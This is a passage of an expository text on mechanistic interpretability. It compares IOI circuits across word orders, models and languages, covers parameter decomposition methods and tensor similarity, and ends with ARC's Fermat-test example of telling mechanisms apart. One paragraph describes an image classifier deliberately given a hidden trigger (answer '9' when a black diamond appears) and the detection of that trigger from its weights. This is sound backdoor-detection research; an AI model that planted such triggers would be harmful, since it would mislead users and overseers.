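Suppose that in a prompt of 15 tokens, "Mary" has a score of 3 and the other 14 tokens have scores of 0. The attention weight on "Mary" is then $e^3/(e^3+14)$, or 0.59. Removing the largest contribution lowers the score to 1 and the weight to 0.16. For IOI, the threshold is 2.5 times the weight each token would get if the head attended to all of them equally, which here is 2.5 / 15 = 0.17. The weight of 0.16 is below the threshold, so the search stops with one signal.

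The researchers do the same for what earlier components wrote at the positions the head reads from. They then repeat the trace for each head that wrote a signal, until no heads are left. The process starts from the components that directly raise the logit of the right answer and produces a circuit for one prompt, in which each connection also records a channel.

The threshold is a rule of thumb. Franco and colleagues chose it by looking at where unusually strong attention weights begin to stand out. For prompts in several languages, they used 1.5 times the equal share instead of 2.5. In the example, that would lower the threshold to 0.10. The search would also have to remove the contribution of 0.7, so the head would have two signals instead of one.

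The method also assumes that the channels correspond to something the model uses. They are computed directly from the weights, so they are fixed for a given model, whereas features learned by a separate network can change each time that network is trained. But a head's channels are orthogonal to each other, and *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features* (2026) points out that several features can align with them only if those features are nearly orthogonal too. The paper reports evidence of such alignment in GPT-2 and Pythia. With superposition, the alignment can't be perfect, because there are more features than orthogonal directions.

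### Word order in three models

Franco and colleagues wrote 3,000 IOI prompts, 100 for each combination of 15 wordings and two word orders, and traced a circuit for every prompt that the model answered correctly. They described each circuit as a list of connections and channels, calculated the overlap between every pair of circuits, and used an algorithm to group similar circuits. They gave the algorithm no information about word order or wording.

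In GPT-2 small, the circuits split cleanly into an ABBA group and a BABA group, with no clear grouping by wording. In Pythia-160M, a model of similar size, they split by wording and showed little grouping by word order. In the larger Gemma-2 2B, they separated somewhat by word order, but several groups mixed word orders and wordings. By this measure, the number of IOI circuits depends on the model. The models may well work differently, so this isn't an objection to the view.

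Lists of components separated the types of prompt least well, lists of connections did better, and lists that included channels did best. This fits the view, because it suggests that much of the difference lies in what the same components pass to each other. More detailed lists can also differ more by chance, but chance differences wouldn't correlate with word order.

A split between groups can still have a simple explanation. In Pythia-160M, the researchers compared a prompt about people "working at the store" with one about people "commuting to the station". The two circuits were very similar, with mostly the same heads passing the same signals about different words. One difference arose because the second prompt contains the word "to" twice. A layer 4 head that marks the repeated name in both prompts also marked the repeated "to". This hardly looks like a second mechanism, since the head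 seems to do the same job on another repeated word.

### What reaches head (9,9)

The ABBA and BABA circuits in GPT-2 small both use head (9,9), meaning head 9 in layer 9, to copy the recipient's name, but the head receives different signals in each. Franco and colleagues took the most typical circuit from each group, added up the signals that reach each head, and calculated the cosine similarity between the two totals, which is 1 for signals in the same direction, 0 for signals at right angles and −1 for opposite signals. Many heads received similar signals in both word orders. For head (9,9), however, the similarity was negative for signals at the final "to" and near zero for signals at the positions it reads from.

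To find out what the signals mean, the researchers had a language model describe them. Their BABA example is "Then, Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to". Four heads mark "Kelly" with a signal described as "second item in a parallel pair". Head (8,6) writes a matching signal at the final "to", and head (9,9) attends to "Kelly" because the two match. In the ABBA example, the recipient comes first, so the model can't identify it as the second item, and the descriptions are vaguer, such as "structural or sequence-completing token". In both examples, other signals mark the recipient's name as a proper noun. Franco and colleagues conclude that the same head receives its input through different upstream mechanisms in the two word orders.

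The descriptions are the weakest part of the evidence. In the larger test, one language model read the 40 passages where a signal was strongest and described what they had in common. Another then judged whether the description fitted 20 of those passages and 20 random ones. A signal counted as interpretable if the judge accepted the description significantly more often for the strong passages. This was true of 63% of signals in GPT-2 small, 50% in Pythia-160M and 31% in Gemma-2 2B. Even this standard is lenient, because the judge's median accuracy was only 70%, 65% and 60% respectively, when guessing would give 50%.

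For the comparison of ABBA and BABA prompts, a stronger model wrote the descriptions, but only for one typical prompt in each word order. A vague description might mean that the signal is vague, or that the model described it poorly. So it is risky to conclude from the wording alone that GPT-2 small uses a looser cue for ABBA prompts.

### The same heads in several languages

Studies of multilingual models appear to disagree. In *The Same But Different*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) compared IOI in English and Chinese in BLOOM-560M, a small multilingual model. They recorded how often each head was important across 50 prompts in each language. These frequencies had a correlation of 0.72 between the two languages, compared with 0.48 between English IOI and an English past-tense task. Using path patching, they found mostly the same heads in the same roles, and concluded that the model uses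 a single circuit for both languages.

They also found similar circuits in GPT-2 small and in a separately trained Chinese model with the same architecture. "The same circuit" can therefore mean two things. These two models have no weights in common, so they can share only a circuit's design, whereas in BLOOM-560M the two languages use the same heads.

The components also differ when the two languages require different operations. English verbs usually change form in the past tense, while Chinese verbs don't. In Qwen2-0.5B, Zhang and colleagues found heads that copy the verb in both languages, and two heads that promote past-tense forms and matter mainly in English. Ablating the last few MLP blocks reduced the model's top-1 accuracy on English verbs from 58% to 18%. Accuracy on Chinese verbs barely changed, from 25% to 24%, although it was low to begin with.

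Gidi, Almudévar and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Circuits for Shared Grammar*, found a similar pattern for subject-verb agreement in 29 languages. The heads used for languages whose verbs change with the subject were more alike than the heads used for languages whose verbs don't. In the third person singular, where English verbs change ("I walk" but "she walks"), the heads used for English were more like those used for the languages with changing verbs. The shared heads also tended to attend to the same kinds of words in different languages, though this doesn't show that they did so in response to the same signals.

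Franco and colleagues compared the signals on 800 IOI prompts in English, Spanish, French and Portuguese. In mGPT, another multilingual model, most of the same heads and MLP blocks were active in all four languages. The circuits grouped first by word order, then by language within each word order. So some signals seem to be common to the four languages and others specific to one. In Gemma-2 2B, the circuits grouped by language rather than word order.

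Related languages had more similar circuits. The distance between two languages' circuits correlated with the difference in their syntax, at 0.83 in mGPT and 0.80 in Gemma-2 2B. With four languages there are only six pairs to compare, and the researchers call this result suggestive.

These findings are compatible with those of Zhang and colleagues, who compared heads and their roles but not the signals between them. Both studies found that the languages share components. Zhang and colleagues call this a single circuit, while the other study stresses the differences in what the components pass to each other. The studies used different models and mostly different languages, so a real disagreement could still turn up.

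A language-specific signal also doesn't necessarily do a language-specific job. A stronger test is to use a signal from one language in another. *On the Similarity of Circuits across Languages* (Ferrando and Costa-jussà, 2024) does this for subject-verb agreement in Gemma 2B. One head writes whether the subject is singular or plural along a single direction, and neurons in later MLP blocks read it. The researchers found this direction using English sentences. Adding it to the head's output on Spanish sentences changed the predicted verb from singular to plural, and subtracting it did the reverse. If signals decide whether two circuits are the same, English and Spanish share at least this part of a mechanism.

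### Opposite signals in one circuit

The same experiment raises a problem for the view. The most important of those neurons has a positive activation when the subject is plural and a negative one when it is singular, so it receives opposite signals in the two cases. If opposite signals into the same component made two mechanisms, Gemma 2B would have one mechanism for singular agreement and another for plural agreement. It seems much more natural to say that it has one agreement mechanism, which has to represent both singular and plural.

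Head (9,9) may be a similar case. *Talking Heads* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2024) studied the inhibition heads that steer it away from the repeated name in GPT-2 small. The researchers used singular value decomposition to split each head's output matrix into pieces, and one or two pieces carried most of the effect on head (9,9). Each piece can write only along a single line. The outputs fell on one side of zero when the first name was the one to avoid, and on the other when the second name was. The researchers could make head (9,9) prefer either name, whatever the order of the names in the prompt, by replacing an inhibition head's output with a chosen point on the line.

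Two signals on opposite sides of zero along one line have a cosine similarity of −1. Unrelated signals would have a similarity close to 0, since the similarity of two random directions in a 64-dimensional space typically differs from 0 by only about 0.12. One mechanism with two settings would therefore produce the kind of negative similarity that Franco and colleagues found at the final "to". They present it as evidence of distinct mechanisms, but someone else could present it as evidence of one circuit in two activation states, because a different signal into the same head is by definition a difference in activation state.

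*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) gives more evidence of a single setting. It identifies one direction in the residual stream, just after the inhibition heads, that distinguishes the two word orders. Patching only this direction from a prompt with the names in the other order made GPT-2 small predict the wrong name 74.8% of the time. Patching the entire residual stream at that position did so 54.8% of the time.

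However, the same paper uses a small network to show that patching a direction can mislead. For an input $x$, the network has three hidden values, $(x, 0, x)$, and its output is twice the second value plus the third. The third value carries the input to the output, the first has no effect, and the second is zero for every input. Patching from a run on 5 into a run on 1, along a direction that mixes the first two values equally, changes the hidden values from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1). The output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. The patch produces this result by activating the second value, which the network never normally uses, so the direction only appears to carry the input to the output.

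The researchers found a misleading direction of this kind in one of GPT-2 small's MLP blocks, but the direction in the residual stream passed their checks. For instance, it still changed 63.1% of predictions after they removed the part that the main name-copying heads can't read.

Longer lists make it even harder to count each signal as a mechanism. Merullo and colleagues gave GPT-2 small a list of objects, repeated the list with one object missing, and had the model name the missing one. By varying three pieces of the inhibition heads' output together, they could direct head (9,9) to different places in the list. Each item had its own region in this three-dimensional space, but the regions began to break up at around nine or ten items. For a list of eight objects, we could more sensibly say that one mechanism takes a position in the list as its argument than count eight mechanisms, one for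 each signal.

### Facts that would separate the two descriptions

Opposite signals can't explain everything that Franco and colleagues found. Their lists show which channels a component uses but not whether the signal is positive or negative. If word order changed only the sign, the ABBA and BABA lists would be the same and the algorithm couldn't have separated them. Some connections or channels must therefore appear on the lists for only one word order. A single setting also doesn't explain why the signals at the positions that head (9,9) reads from had a similarity near zero rather than a negative similarity.

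For the most part, the same inhibition heads write both settings of the signal to head (9,9), so this part of the model looks like one circuit in two states. The four heads that mark "Kelly" as the second item are better candidates for a separate mechanism, since the account of the ABBA example doesn't include them.

But a component can be missing from a circuit and still belong to the computation, as neuron h did in the network that returns the larger of two numbers. In an ABBA prompt the second name is "John", and the four heads might mark that name. Head (9,9) could then use the mark to avoid "John", just as it uses the mark on "Kelly" to attend to "Kelly". Researchers could check what the four heads write on ABBA prompts. If the heads mark whichever name comes second, and the model depends on the mark in both word orders, there is one circuit that uses the mark in two ways. If damaging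 the heads affects only BABA prompts, and other heads find the recipient in ABBA prompts, there are two upstream mechanisms that share a copying head.

Another test is to see what a signal does in a prompt where its possible meanings would lead to different results. With two names, "attend to the second" and "avoid the first" give the same answer, so ordinary IOI prompts can't distinguish them. *Mixing Mechanisms* (2025) describes three ways a model might retrieve one item that belongs with another, each using different information. Suppose a prompt says that Ann likes pie and Tim likes jam, and asks what Tim likes. The signal that leads to the answer could mean "the second pair", "the pair with Tim" or "jam". If a researcher patched it into a prompt in which Tim likes ham and Ann likes rice, the first meaning would give "rice" and the second "ham", while the third would fail because there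 is no jam in the new prompt.

Calling the ABBA and BABA signals two mechanisms, rather than one circuit in two states, would add information about the model if they had different effects in a test like this, but not if they differed only in which name they selected.

The work on lists by Sharma and colleagues contains a likely example of a real difference. Besides using filter heads, models can compute early on whether each item meets the condition and store the result as a flag in the item's own representation. Changing the condition in a filter head's query should change which items the model selects if it is using filter heads, but should have little effect if it is relying on stored flags. In that case, changing the flags should change the selection. Unlike two settings of one signal, these two strategies therefore predict different results for the same experiments.

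Asking which components write a signal creates a problem for this view, though. In GPT-2 small, Franco and colleagues found that head (3,2) in the BABA circuit received nearly the same signals as head (4,7) in the ABBA circuit. They suggest that different heads can route similar information. If information decides, this difference between heads shouldn't count as a difference in mechanism. But someone who appeals to different heads to show that the signals into head (9,9) come from different mechanisms is using the identity of components as a test. That may be reasonable, but it needs a rule for when components matter, and the view doesn't include one.

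The tracing method also can't always show where a signal came from, because it doesn't trace back through MLP blocks. In both the ABBA and BABA examples, the same five MLP blocks help mark the recipient's name as a proper noun. The traces show that these blocks wrote the signal, but not which earlier components caused them to write it. The traces would look the same even if the two word orders might lead to that output by different routes or use different neurons within one block.

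## The view that mechanisms are components of the weights

In the traces of GPT-2 small, two different heads received nearly the same signals, and five MLP blocks contributed, but no one knew what happened inside them. Both findings would make sense if heads and MLP blocks were the wrong units. One head may take part in many computations, and one computation may extend over several heads and layers. On this view, researchers should ignore the boundaries between heads and blocks and split the weights directly into components.

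This view splits the weights into parameter components, or pieces for short. The pieces have to sum to the original weights, and each input should need as few of them as possible. Two inputs use the same mechanism if they need the same pieces, and distinct circuits if they need different ones. This gives the question a definite form even when two computations share neurons or individual weights. For example, the two-by-two matrix from earlier splits into its top row and its bottom row, and each of the two inputs needs only one row.

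The choice of pieces matters in the network that returns the larger of two numbers. Its neuron computes ReLU(a − b), so its input weights are [1 −1]. We could keep these as one piece or split them into [1 0] and [0 −1]. If we keep them as one piece, the input (5, 2) needs it and (2, 5) doesn't, because on (2, 5) the neuron outputs zero whether we keep the piece, halve it or remove it. If we split them, (5, 2) needs both pieces and (2, 5) needs [0 −1], because removing only that piece on (2, 5) turns the neuron on and changes the answer from 5 to 7. Keeping the weights together is better because each input then needs one piece fewer.

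By this standard the two inputs use different mechanisms, only one of which includes the comparison. This answer is definite but slightly odd, since the comparison counts as unused on (2, 5), where copying $b$ was right only because the comparison came out negative.

### Three demands on the pieces

In *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) turned the idea into a procedure called attribution-based parameter decomposition. They imagine a network that stores the fact that the sky is blue in neurons scattered over several layers, and they contend that a single direction in the space of all the weights still holds this fact. Changing the weights along that direction changes the output on inputs that use the fact, while removing that part of the weights should make no difference on other inputs.

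The procedure starts with candidate pieces, each with as many parameters as the whole network, and trains them to meet three conditions. The first condition is that the pieces sum to the original weights, so training penalises the squared difference between their sum and those weights. Without this condition, the pieces could reproduce the network's outputs through an unrelated computation.

The second requirement is that a few pieces are enough to approximate the network's output on each input. The procedure runs the network and uses gradients (estimates of how the output responds to small changes) to score each piece's contribution. It then sums only the $k$ highest-scoring pieces, runs the network again with that sum as its weights, and adjusts the pieces to bring the second output closer to the first.

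The third demand is that each piece be simple. Otherwise the whole network could count as one piece, which would meet the first two perfectly. Braun and colleagues measure simplicity by rank, which for a matrix is the number of independent directions it can write to. A rank-one matrix reads from one direction and writes to one direction. Training penalises pieces that have a high rank or span many layers.

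The method was tested on three small networks. The first stores five features in two numbers and recovers them. Each feature has its own column of weights, so the correct decomposition has five pieces, each containing one column. The second seems to compute 100 functions with 50 neurons, and the third does the same task with its neurons divided between two layers. In all three, the method found roughly one piece per feature or function, including functions whose neurons were in different layers.

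### Testing pieces at random

This first method was impractical for larger networks, because every piece took as much memory as the network itself. It also required a good guess for $k$, and gradients are often poor estimates of what removing a piece would do. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, instead write each weight matrix as a sum of rank-one pieces,

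$$W \approx \sum_c u_c v_c^\top,$$

where piece $c$ reads from direction $v_c$ and writes to direction $u_c$. There can be more pieces than the matrix has rows or columns, which allows for superposition.

A second, trained network predicts how necessary each piece is for each input, on a scale from 0 to 1. The procedure then multiplies every piece by a random number between its predicted score and 1. Training penalises changes in the output as well as high scores. A piece can therefore score 0 only if the output stays about the same whether the piece is removed, halved or left alone, whatever happens to the other unneeded pieces.

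This test helps decide between one mechanism and two. Suppose a model doubles numbers with a single weight of 2, whether they arrive as digits or as words. We could write that weight as the sum of three components, with 2 for digits, 2 for words and −2 to keep the total at 2. Each of the first two gives the right answer on its own inputs when the other components are off. But if the component for words is also on while the model handles digits, with −2 still off, the weight becomes 4 and the answer is wrong. The split therefore fails the test, as it should, because the model has only one weight for both kinds of input. If the model had separate weights for words, leaving them on wouldn't change its answers for digits.

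Bushnaq and colleagues recovered the expected pieces in the same toy networks and in some harder ones. One of the harder networks stores five features in two numbers, copies them unchanged, and then recovers the features. The stochastic method found five pieces for storing the features and two for copying, while the earlier method failed on this network. Two inputs with different features need different storage pieces but the same copying pieces, so they share part of their mechanism.

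### A language model with 67 million parameters

Random ablations rarely include the most damaging combination. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) therefore also search for, and train against, the settings of supposedly unneeded components that damage the output most. They applied this adversarial method to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters, whereas earlier work had decomposed only a single layer of GPT-2 small.

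The decomposition covers all 24 weight matrices in the model's attention and MLP layers. About 10,000 rank-one pieces are in use, and on average 205 of them (about 2%) matter at any one token position.

Most of the attention pieces extend over several heads. Several heads in the second layer attend to the preceding few tokens, and researchers who count heads would probably list several "previous token heads". In the decomposition, one query piece and one key piece account for much of this behaviour in all of them. Removing that query piece sharply reduced attention to recent tokens in every head that had attended there strongly, while removing any other query piece made no visible difference. The heads seem to read mostly different information from those tokens, so they share the process that directs attention more than the process that uses the information.

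Another query piece responds strongly to most linking verbs, such as "is" and "seems", but it usually matters only when a word like "it" or "there" came earlier. A query affects attention only if some earlier position has a matching key, so the same activity can matter in one sentence but not in another.

The decomposition only approximates the model. When Bushnaq and colleagues kept only the pieces each input supposedly needs, performance dropped to what the original model had reached after roughly 8% to 12% of its training. Two inputs that need the same pieces might therefore differ in some way the decomposition misses.

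### The princess and the prince

Bushnaq and colleagues compared two prompts that are much like the pairs in this debate. After "The princess lost", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586, and after "The prince lost", it gives "his" a probability of 0.512. They found 150 components that matter for "her" and 160 that matter for "his". The two sets share 95 components at the same positions, out of 215 distinct components in total, an overlap of 0.44.

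Some of the shared pieces respond to the verb "lost" and favour a pronoun after it. Only the first set contains the pieces that carry information about being female from "princess" to the next position. The model seems to have one mechanism for expecting a pronoun here and to use additional pieces to choose "her".

The figure of 0.44 is less reliable than this description, because the penalty for keeping pieces was 0.09 in the princess search and 0.05 in the prince search. A search with a weaker penalty generally keeps more pieces, so some of the difference between the sets may come from the unequal penalties.

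The choice of test makes an even bigger difference. When the test required only that the model still predict the right pronoun with every other piece turned off, six pieces were enough for each prompt. The six for the princess prompt gave "her" a probability of 0.895, compared with 0.586 in the full model. The two sets of six share no pieces, so the same decomposition of the same model gives an overlap of 0 under this test and 0.44 under the other.

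The larger sets' resistance to harmful ablations is a good reason to prefer them. A short search for such ablations among the other pieces pushed the probability of "her" below 0.0005 when the six princess pieces were fixed, but the probability stayed at 0.443 when the 150 pieces were fixed. The six pieces are enough to produce the word, but they don't suppress the other pieces that promote different words, and those pieces are present when the model runs normally.

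This is a reason for caution in circuit research generally, since most faithfulness tests ablate everything outside the circuit at once. In another example, the model closed an angled bracket with a probability of 0.547. Removing the second layer's relevant attention output pieces from the full model reduced this to 0.015. The probability stayed at about 1 when the same pieces were removed from the circuit after everything outside it had been ablated, so the usual test would have missed pieces that the model depends on.

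### Directions that change the output

A mechanism in the weights should also show up as a direction in weight space along which small changes affect the model's output on some inputs and not others. Chrisman, Bushnaq and Sharkey (2025), in *Identifying Sparsely Active Circuits Through Local Loss Landscape Decomposition*, look for such directions without trying to reconstruct the weights.

One method compares the network's output for an input with its output for another, randomly chosen input. It then calculates a gradient, which gives the effect of a small change in each weight on the gap between the two outputs. Training finds a set of directions in weight space such that, for each pair of inputs, combining a few of them approximately reproduces the gradient. The network uses a direction on an input if moving the weights along it changes the output for that input.

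On the network with five features, the method found one direction per feature. It left 19% of the gradient unexplained, which Chrisman and colleagues attribute to interference between features that occur together. This network is a limited test because each of its weights is used for only one feature. Chrisman and colleagues therefore trained a similar network to output random combinations of its inputs, $y = Ax$. Every input affects every output in this second network, so the weights leading to the outputs must be used for several inputs. They call this circuit superposition, and report that their method recovers the intended circuits almost perfectly in their toy networks.

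The directions need not sum to the original weights, so they aren't strictly parameter components. They show where the output is sensitive to small weight changes, which isn't always what produced the output. In the five-feature network, the researchers could turn off a feature entirely by moving the weights far enough along its direction. They note that this is less straightforward in networks that respond to weight changes in more complicated ways.

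### A toy model that changed its meaning

Toy networks are useful because researchers know, or think they know, the right answer. Braun and colleagues trained their 50-neuron network to output $x_i + \mathrm{ReLU}(x_i)$ for each of 100 inputs. It did better than a network that computed only 50 of the functions, so it seemed to compute in superposition.

Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, found a different source for the advantage. The network stores its 100 inputs along random directions in the residual stream, and these directions aren't exactly at right angles. Reading one input therefore also picks up a little of the others. They show that training this network is equivalent to training a simpler one on the target

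$$y = \mathrm{ReLU}(x) + Mx,$$

where the matrix $M$ mixes the inputs together. The network can reduce its error by fitting the mixing term.

To test this, they set $M$ to zero. When an input occurs, it is equally likely to have any value from −1 to 1, so a network that ignores its function has an average squared error of

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\int_{-1}^{1} \mathrm{ReLU}(x)^2\,dx = \tfrac{1}{6}.$$

A network that computes half the functions perfectly and ignores the other half has an average error of 1/12, or about 0.083. Without the mixing term, the trained networks did no better than this on sparse inputs. A network trained with mixing went straight back to that level when the researchers trained it further without mixing. The advantage of mixing also grew with the size of $M$, up to a point. Bhagat and colleagues haven't fully worked out what the network does, so they put "probably" in their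 title.

The decompositions of this network may still accurately describe how it uses its weights. But researchers expected one piece per function because they thought the network computed 100 separate functions. If it mostly exploits the mixing, finding one piece per function is much weaker evidence that the method identifies real mechanisms.

The two versions of the method also give different results for this network. Both split the neurons' incoming weights into 100 pieces, one per input. For the outgoing weights, the first version again produced about 100 pieces, while the stochastic version produced 50 rank-one pieces that are all active together and so form one mechanism. Two inputs would therefore use different output mechanisms under the first version but the same one under the second. Bushnaq and colleagues think the stochastic result is more accurate because it reproduces the network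 more cleanly, and they attribute the first version's result to a poor choice of $k$. They may be right, but they were unsure beforehand which result to expect, so the toy network couldn't serve as an independent check.

### Building the circuits in by hand

A safer test is to construct a network out of known circuits. *Circuits in Superposition*, a 2024 post by Bushnaq and Mendel, and its 2025 sequel take many small networks and write them all into the weights of one larger network. In outline, each large weight matrix is a sum

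$$W = \sum_t E_t\, w_t\, R_t,$$

where $R_t$ reads small network $t$'s values from the large network, $w_t$ contains that small network's weights, and $E_t$ writes the result onto the neurons assigned to it. The terms sum to the full weights by design, and the builder knows which small networks each input uses. The small networks share neurons, so a count of active neurons wouldn't reveal the right answer.

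Even here, a decomposition can go wrong in two opposite ways. The first is that it can merge circuits. In one version of the ping-pong arrangement described earlier, 64 rank-one circuits run in layers of 21 neurons, in groups of eight that start or end at the same neurons. Suppose that eight circuits read from different directions $v_1, \dots, v_8$ but all write to $u$. Their sum is

$$u v_1^\top + \dots + u v_8^\top = u\,(v_1 + \dots + v_8)^\top,$$

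which is again a rank-one matrix. Every input that uses any of the eight circuits needs this one piece, so a method that only minimises the number of needed pieces has no reason to divide it. It would find eight mechanisms instead of 64.

The adversarial method adds an extra penalty for pieces that many tokens need. One piece needed by 1,000 tokens has a penalty of about 9,970, while two pieces each needed by 500 tokens have a combined penalty of about 8,970, so splitting a piece lowers the penalty if the halves are separable. Bushnaq and colleagues added this penalty partly because they had seen signs that some pieces did two unrelated jobs, depending on whether the incoming signal was strongly positive or strongly negative.

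The opposite error is to treat every circuit as necessary on every input. A model might have 100 idle circuits, half of which add 0.01 of noise to the output while the other half subtract 0.01, so their effects cancel. A search for the most harmful ablation could remove all the circuits that subtract and keep all those that add, which would shift the output by 0.5. Under this strictest test, none of the idle circuits could safely be ignored, even though each changes the output by only 0.01, and all inputs would seem to use the same enormous mechanism.

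To avoid this, Bushnaq and colleagues evaluate their model with ablations that must do damage across many inputs at once. This rules out most searches that exploit accidental noise on one input, but it doesn't determine how long the search should run. They measured how far the output probabilities moved from the original model's, where 0 means no change, and found a value of 0.83 after 20 search steps and 40 after 320. They say they have no fully satisfying rule for how much robustness to require, and suggest considering which ablations researchers would realistically perform.

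### What the split depends on

The pieces also depend on the inputs used to find them. Suppose a model has separate mechanisms for adding digits and adding number words, but every sum in the data appears in both forms side by side. If the two mechanisms always run together at the same positions, a method that groups pieces by when the model's output depends on them will find one mechanism. It would find two on data where the forms appear separately. The weights are the same either way, so on this view mechanisms still depend partly on the dataset, as ordinary circuits do.

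The result also depends on how strongly the method penalizes needed pieces. In the network with 50 neurons, a weak penalty gave several pieces per input, and a strong one split the output mechanism into about one piece per function. A moderate penalty gave the answer that Bushnaq and colleagues consider correct. A very strong penalty also made the output less accurate, which would give researchers some warning when they don't know a network's mechanisms. In the deeper toy networks, the results also varied with the random seed.

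Rank-one pieces are usually only parts of a mechanism, so someone has to decide which ones belong together. The rule in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* trades off the number of mechanisms against their complexity, using a setting called $\alpha$. If the model needs two pieces equally often, and needs the second with probability $p$ when it needs the first, the rule joins them when

$$\alpha < \frac{p}{1-p}\cdot\frac{\log_2 k}{2},$$

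where $k$ is the current number of groups. With 10,000 groups and $p = 0.4$, the right-hand side is 0.67 × 6.64, or about 4.4. The two pieces are one mechanism if $\alpha$ is 1 and two mechanisms if it is 10. Bushnaq and colleagues didn't tune this setting carefully, and mostly studied pieces without grouping them.

The similarity measure used for grouping can also change the result. In *Functioning coactivation, not Fisher, recovers published residual-MLP mechanisms*, Mayner kept existing decompositions fixed and varied only this measure. Grouping pieces that the network needs at the same time recovered the published mechanisms of a toy network. Grouping them by how they affect the output, which Mayner had expected to work better, did not.

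The number of pieces made available matters less. Bushnaq and colleagues repeated the language-model decomposition with half to four times the original number available, and the number in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000 by the count they used for this comparison. Transcoders, a popular method that decomposes activations instead of weights, used nearly every unit available and so kept finding finer divisions. The stable number is good evidence that the rank-one pieces aren't simply a result of how many were made available. It doesn't settle how to group them, and two runs could find different pieces even if the number is the same.

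### Comparing computations without choosing inputs

If the trouble comes from sampling inputs, it might help to compare the weights directly, but this is difficult because different weights can compute the same function. For example, a unit might take inputs $a$ and $b$ and multiply two weighted sums of them. If the first sum has weights (1, 0) and the second has weights (0, 1), the unit computes $ab$. Swapping the two sets of weights gives $ba$, which is the same function. But the full list of weights changes from (1, 0, 0, 1) to (0, 1, 1, 0), and the cosine similarity between the two lists is 0.

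*When Are Two Networks the Same?* (Nissen Gonzalez, Albuquerque and colleagues, 2026) proposes a measure called tensor similarity that removes such differences. It represents each whole network by the coefficients of the polynomial it computes, puts equivalent coefficients into a common form, and takes the cosine similarity between the two networks' coefficients. The two units above have a similarity of 1. In general, the measure equals 1 exactly when two networks compute the same function up to a positive scale factor, however they divide the computation among neurons and layers.

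Comparing models by their weights can reveal changes that ordinary tests miss. Researchers trained an image classifier to recognise digits, then taught it to answer "9" whenever a small black diamond appeared in the picture. On pictures without the diamond, measures based on outputs barely registered the change. Tensor similarity detected it from the weights and located it in the output for "9".

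The measure needs no dataset, but it gives some inputs more weight than others. The version that Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues use is the average agreement between two networks' outputs on inputs drawn from a Gaussian distribution that weights all directions equally. Real activations are not spread evenly across directions, so two mechanisms could be very similar by this measure but differ on the inputs that matter in practice, or the reverse.

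Tensor similarity also applies only to networks built from multiplications and additions. Standard transformers use softmax in their attention heads and functions such as ReLU in their MLP blocks, and neither is a polynomial. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues replace both with products, and their largest experiment is on a two-layer language model with product-based attention. They think no measure for ordinary transformers can be at once independent of data, unaffected by equivalent rewritings of the weights, and fast to compute. We therefore can't use tensor similarity to determine whether GPT-2 small uses one circuit for both ABBA and BABA prompts.

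Even in the networks it covers, tensor similarity depends on which inputs a function reads, as well as what it does with them. A unit that multiplies $a$ by $b$ and a unit that multiplies $c$ by $d$ have a similarity of 0, although both multiply. If a model had one set of weights for adding digits and another for adding number words, and the two sets read their numbers from unrelated directions, their similarity would also be low, even if they added in the same way.

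## The view that the algorithm or the reason decides

Two sets of weights can add in the same way and still have low tensor similarity, which is a problem for anyone who wants to know how a model adds. On another view, the question about two inputs is whether the model gets its answers by the same algorithm, or for the same reason. The components it uses are evidence about this but don't decide it.

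Different components can run the same kind of algorithm. *Leaving the Cave by Breaking the Symmetry* (2026) examines models trained on modular addition, where numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock, in two artificial languages. In each language, the activations contained a compact set of repeating patterns, and removing them eliminated nearly all of the models' accuracy. The two languages may still use different patterns or different complete circuits, so one kind of algorithm may be running in two places. Shared components don't guarantee a shared algorithm either, as the IOI prompts with two repeated names illustrate.

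People often treat "the same algorithm" and "the same reason" as one idea. An example from number theory shows that they can come apart.

### A test that passes for two reasons

Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that works on the theory of AI alignment, gives the example in ARC's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?*. The Fermat test checks whether a number $n$ is prime. It picks a smaller number $a$, computes $a^n$, and passes $n$ if dividing the result by $n$ leaves a remainder of $a$:

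$$a^n \equiv a \pmod n.$$

Every prime passes. Almost all other numbers fail for some choice of $a$, but a few, called Carmichael numbers, pass for every choice. The smallest is 561, which is 3 × 11 × 17.

To see why 561 passes, we need Fermat's little theorem. If $p$ is prime and doesn't divide $a$, then $a^{p-1}$ leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by $p$, and so does $a$ raised to any multiple of $p-1$. For the factors 3, 11 and 17, $p-1$ is 2, 10 and 16, and all three divide 560:

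$$560 = 2 \times 280 = 10 \times 56 = 16 \times 35.$$

So $a^{560}$ leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by each of the three factors, and multiplying by $a$ shows that $a^{561}$ and $a$ leave the same remainder for each. (If a factor divides $a$, both remainders are 0.) The difference between $a^{561}$ and $a$ is therefore a multiple of 3, 11 and 17, and so of 561.

In general, a number $n$ passes for every $a$ if $p-1$ divides $n-1$ for each prime factor $p$ and no prime factor is repeated. ARC's version omits the second condition. Without it, 9 would qualify, because 2 divides 8, but $2^9$ is 512, which leaves a remainder of 8 when divided by 9. A prime such as 523 has only itself as a prime factor, so the first condition only requires 522 to divide 522. For 561, that condition holds because of three separate coincidences, one for each prime factor.

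The test treats the two numbers alike. Raising $a$ to the 523rd power by repeated squaring takes nine squarings and three other multiplications, and so does raising it to the 561st. If a transformer ran this test, damaging any step would presumably spoil the results for both kinds of number, and a circuit found on primes would work on Carmichael numbers. By nearly every criterion so far, there would therefore be one circuit, and the same is true if the algorithm decides. Only someone who says that the reason decides would count two mechanisms.

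One might object that this reason isn't in the network, because no step of the test checks whether 10 divides 560. ARC would answer that explaining a model's behaviour takes facts about its inputs as well as its weights. That is reasonable, but then saying that a network has two mechanisms no longer implies any difference in the machinery.

The difference does show up in the activation state. With $a = 2$, the repeated squaring computes $2^{140}$, which leaves a remainder of 67 when divided by 561, and then $2^{280}$, which leaves 1. If 561 were prime, only the remainders 1 and 560 could leave 1 when squared. But 67 × 67 is 4,489, or 8 × 561 + 1, so 561 can't be prime. The Rabin-Miller test, a stronger relative of the Fermat test, checks for such values. Someone who recorded the Fermat test's intermediate results could therefore distinguish 561 from a prime, if they knew what to look for.

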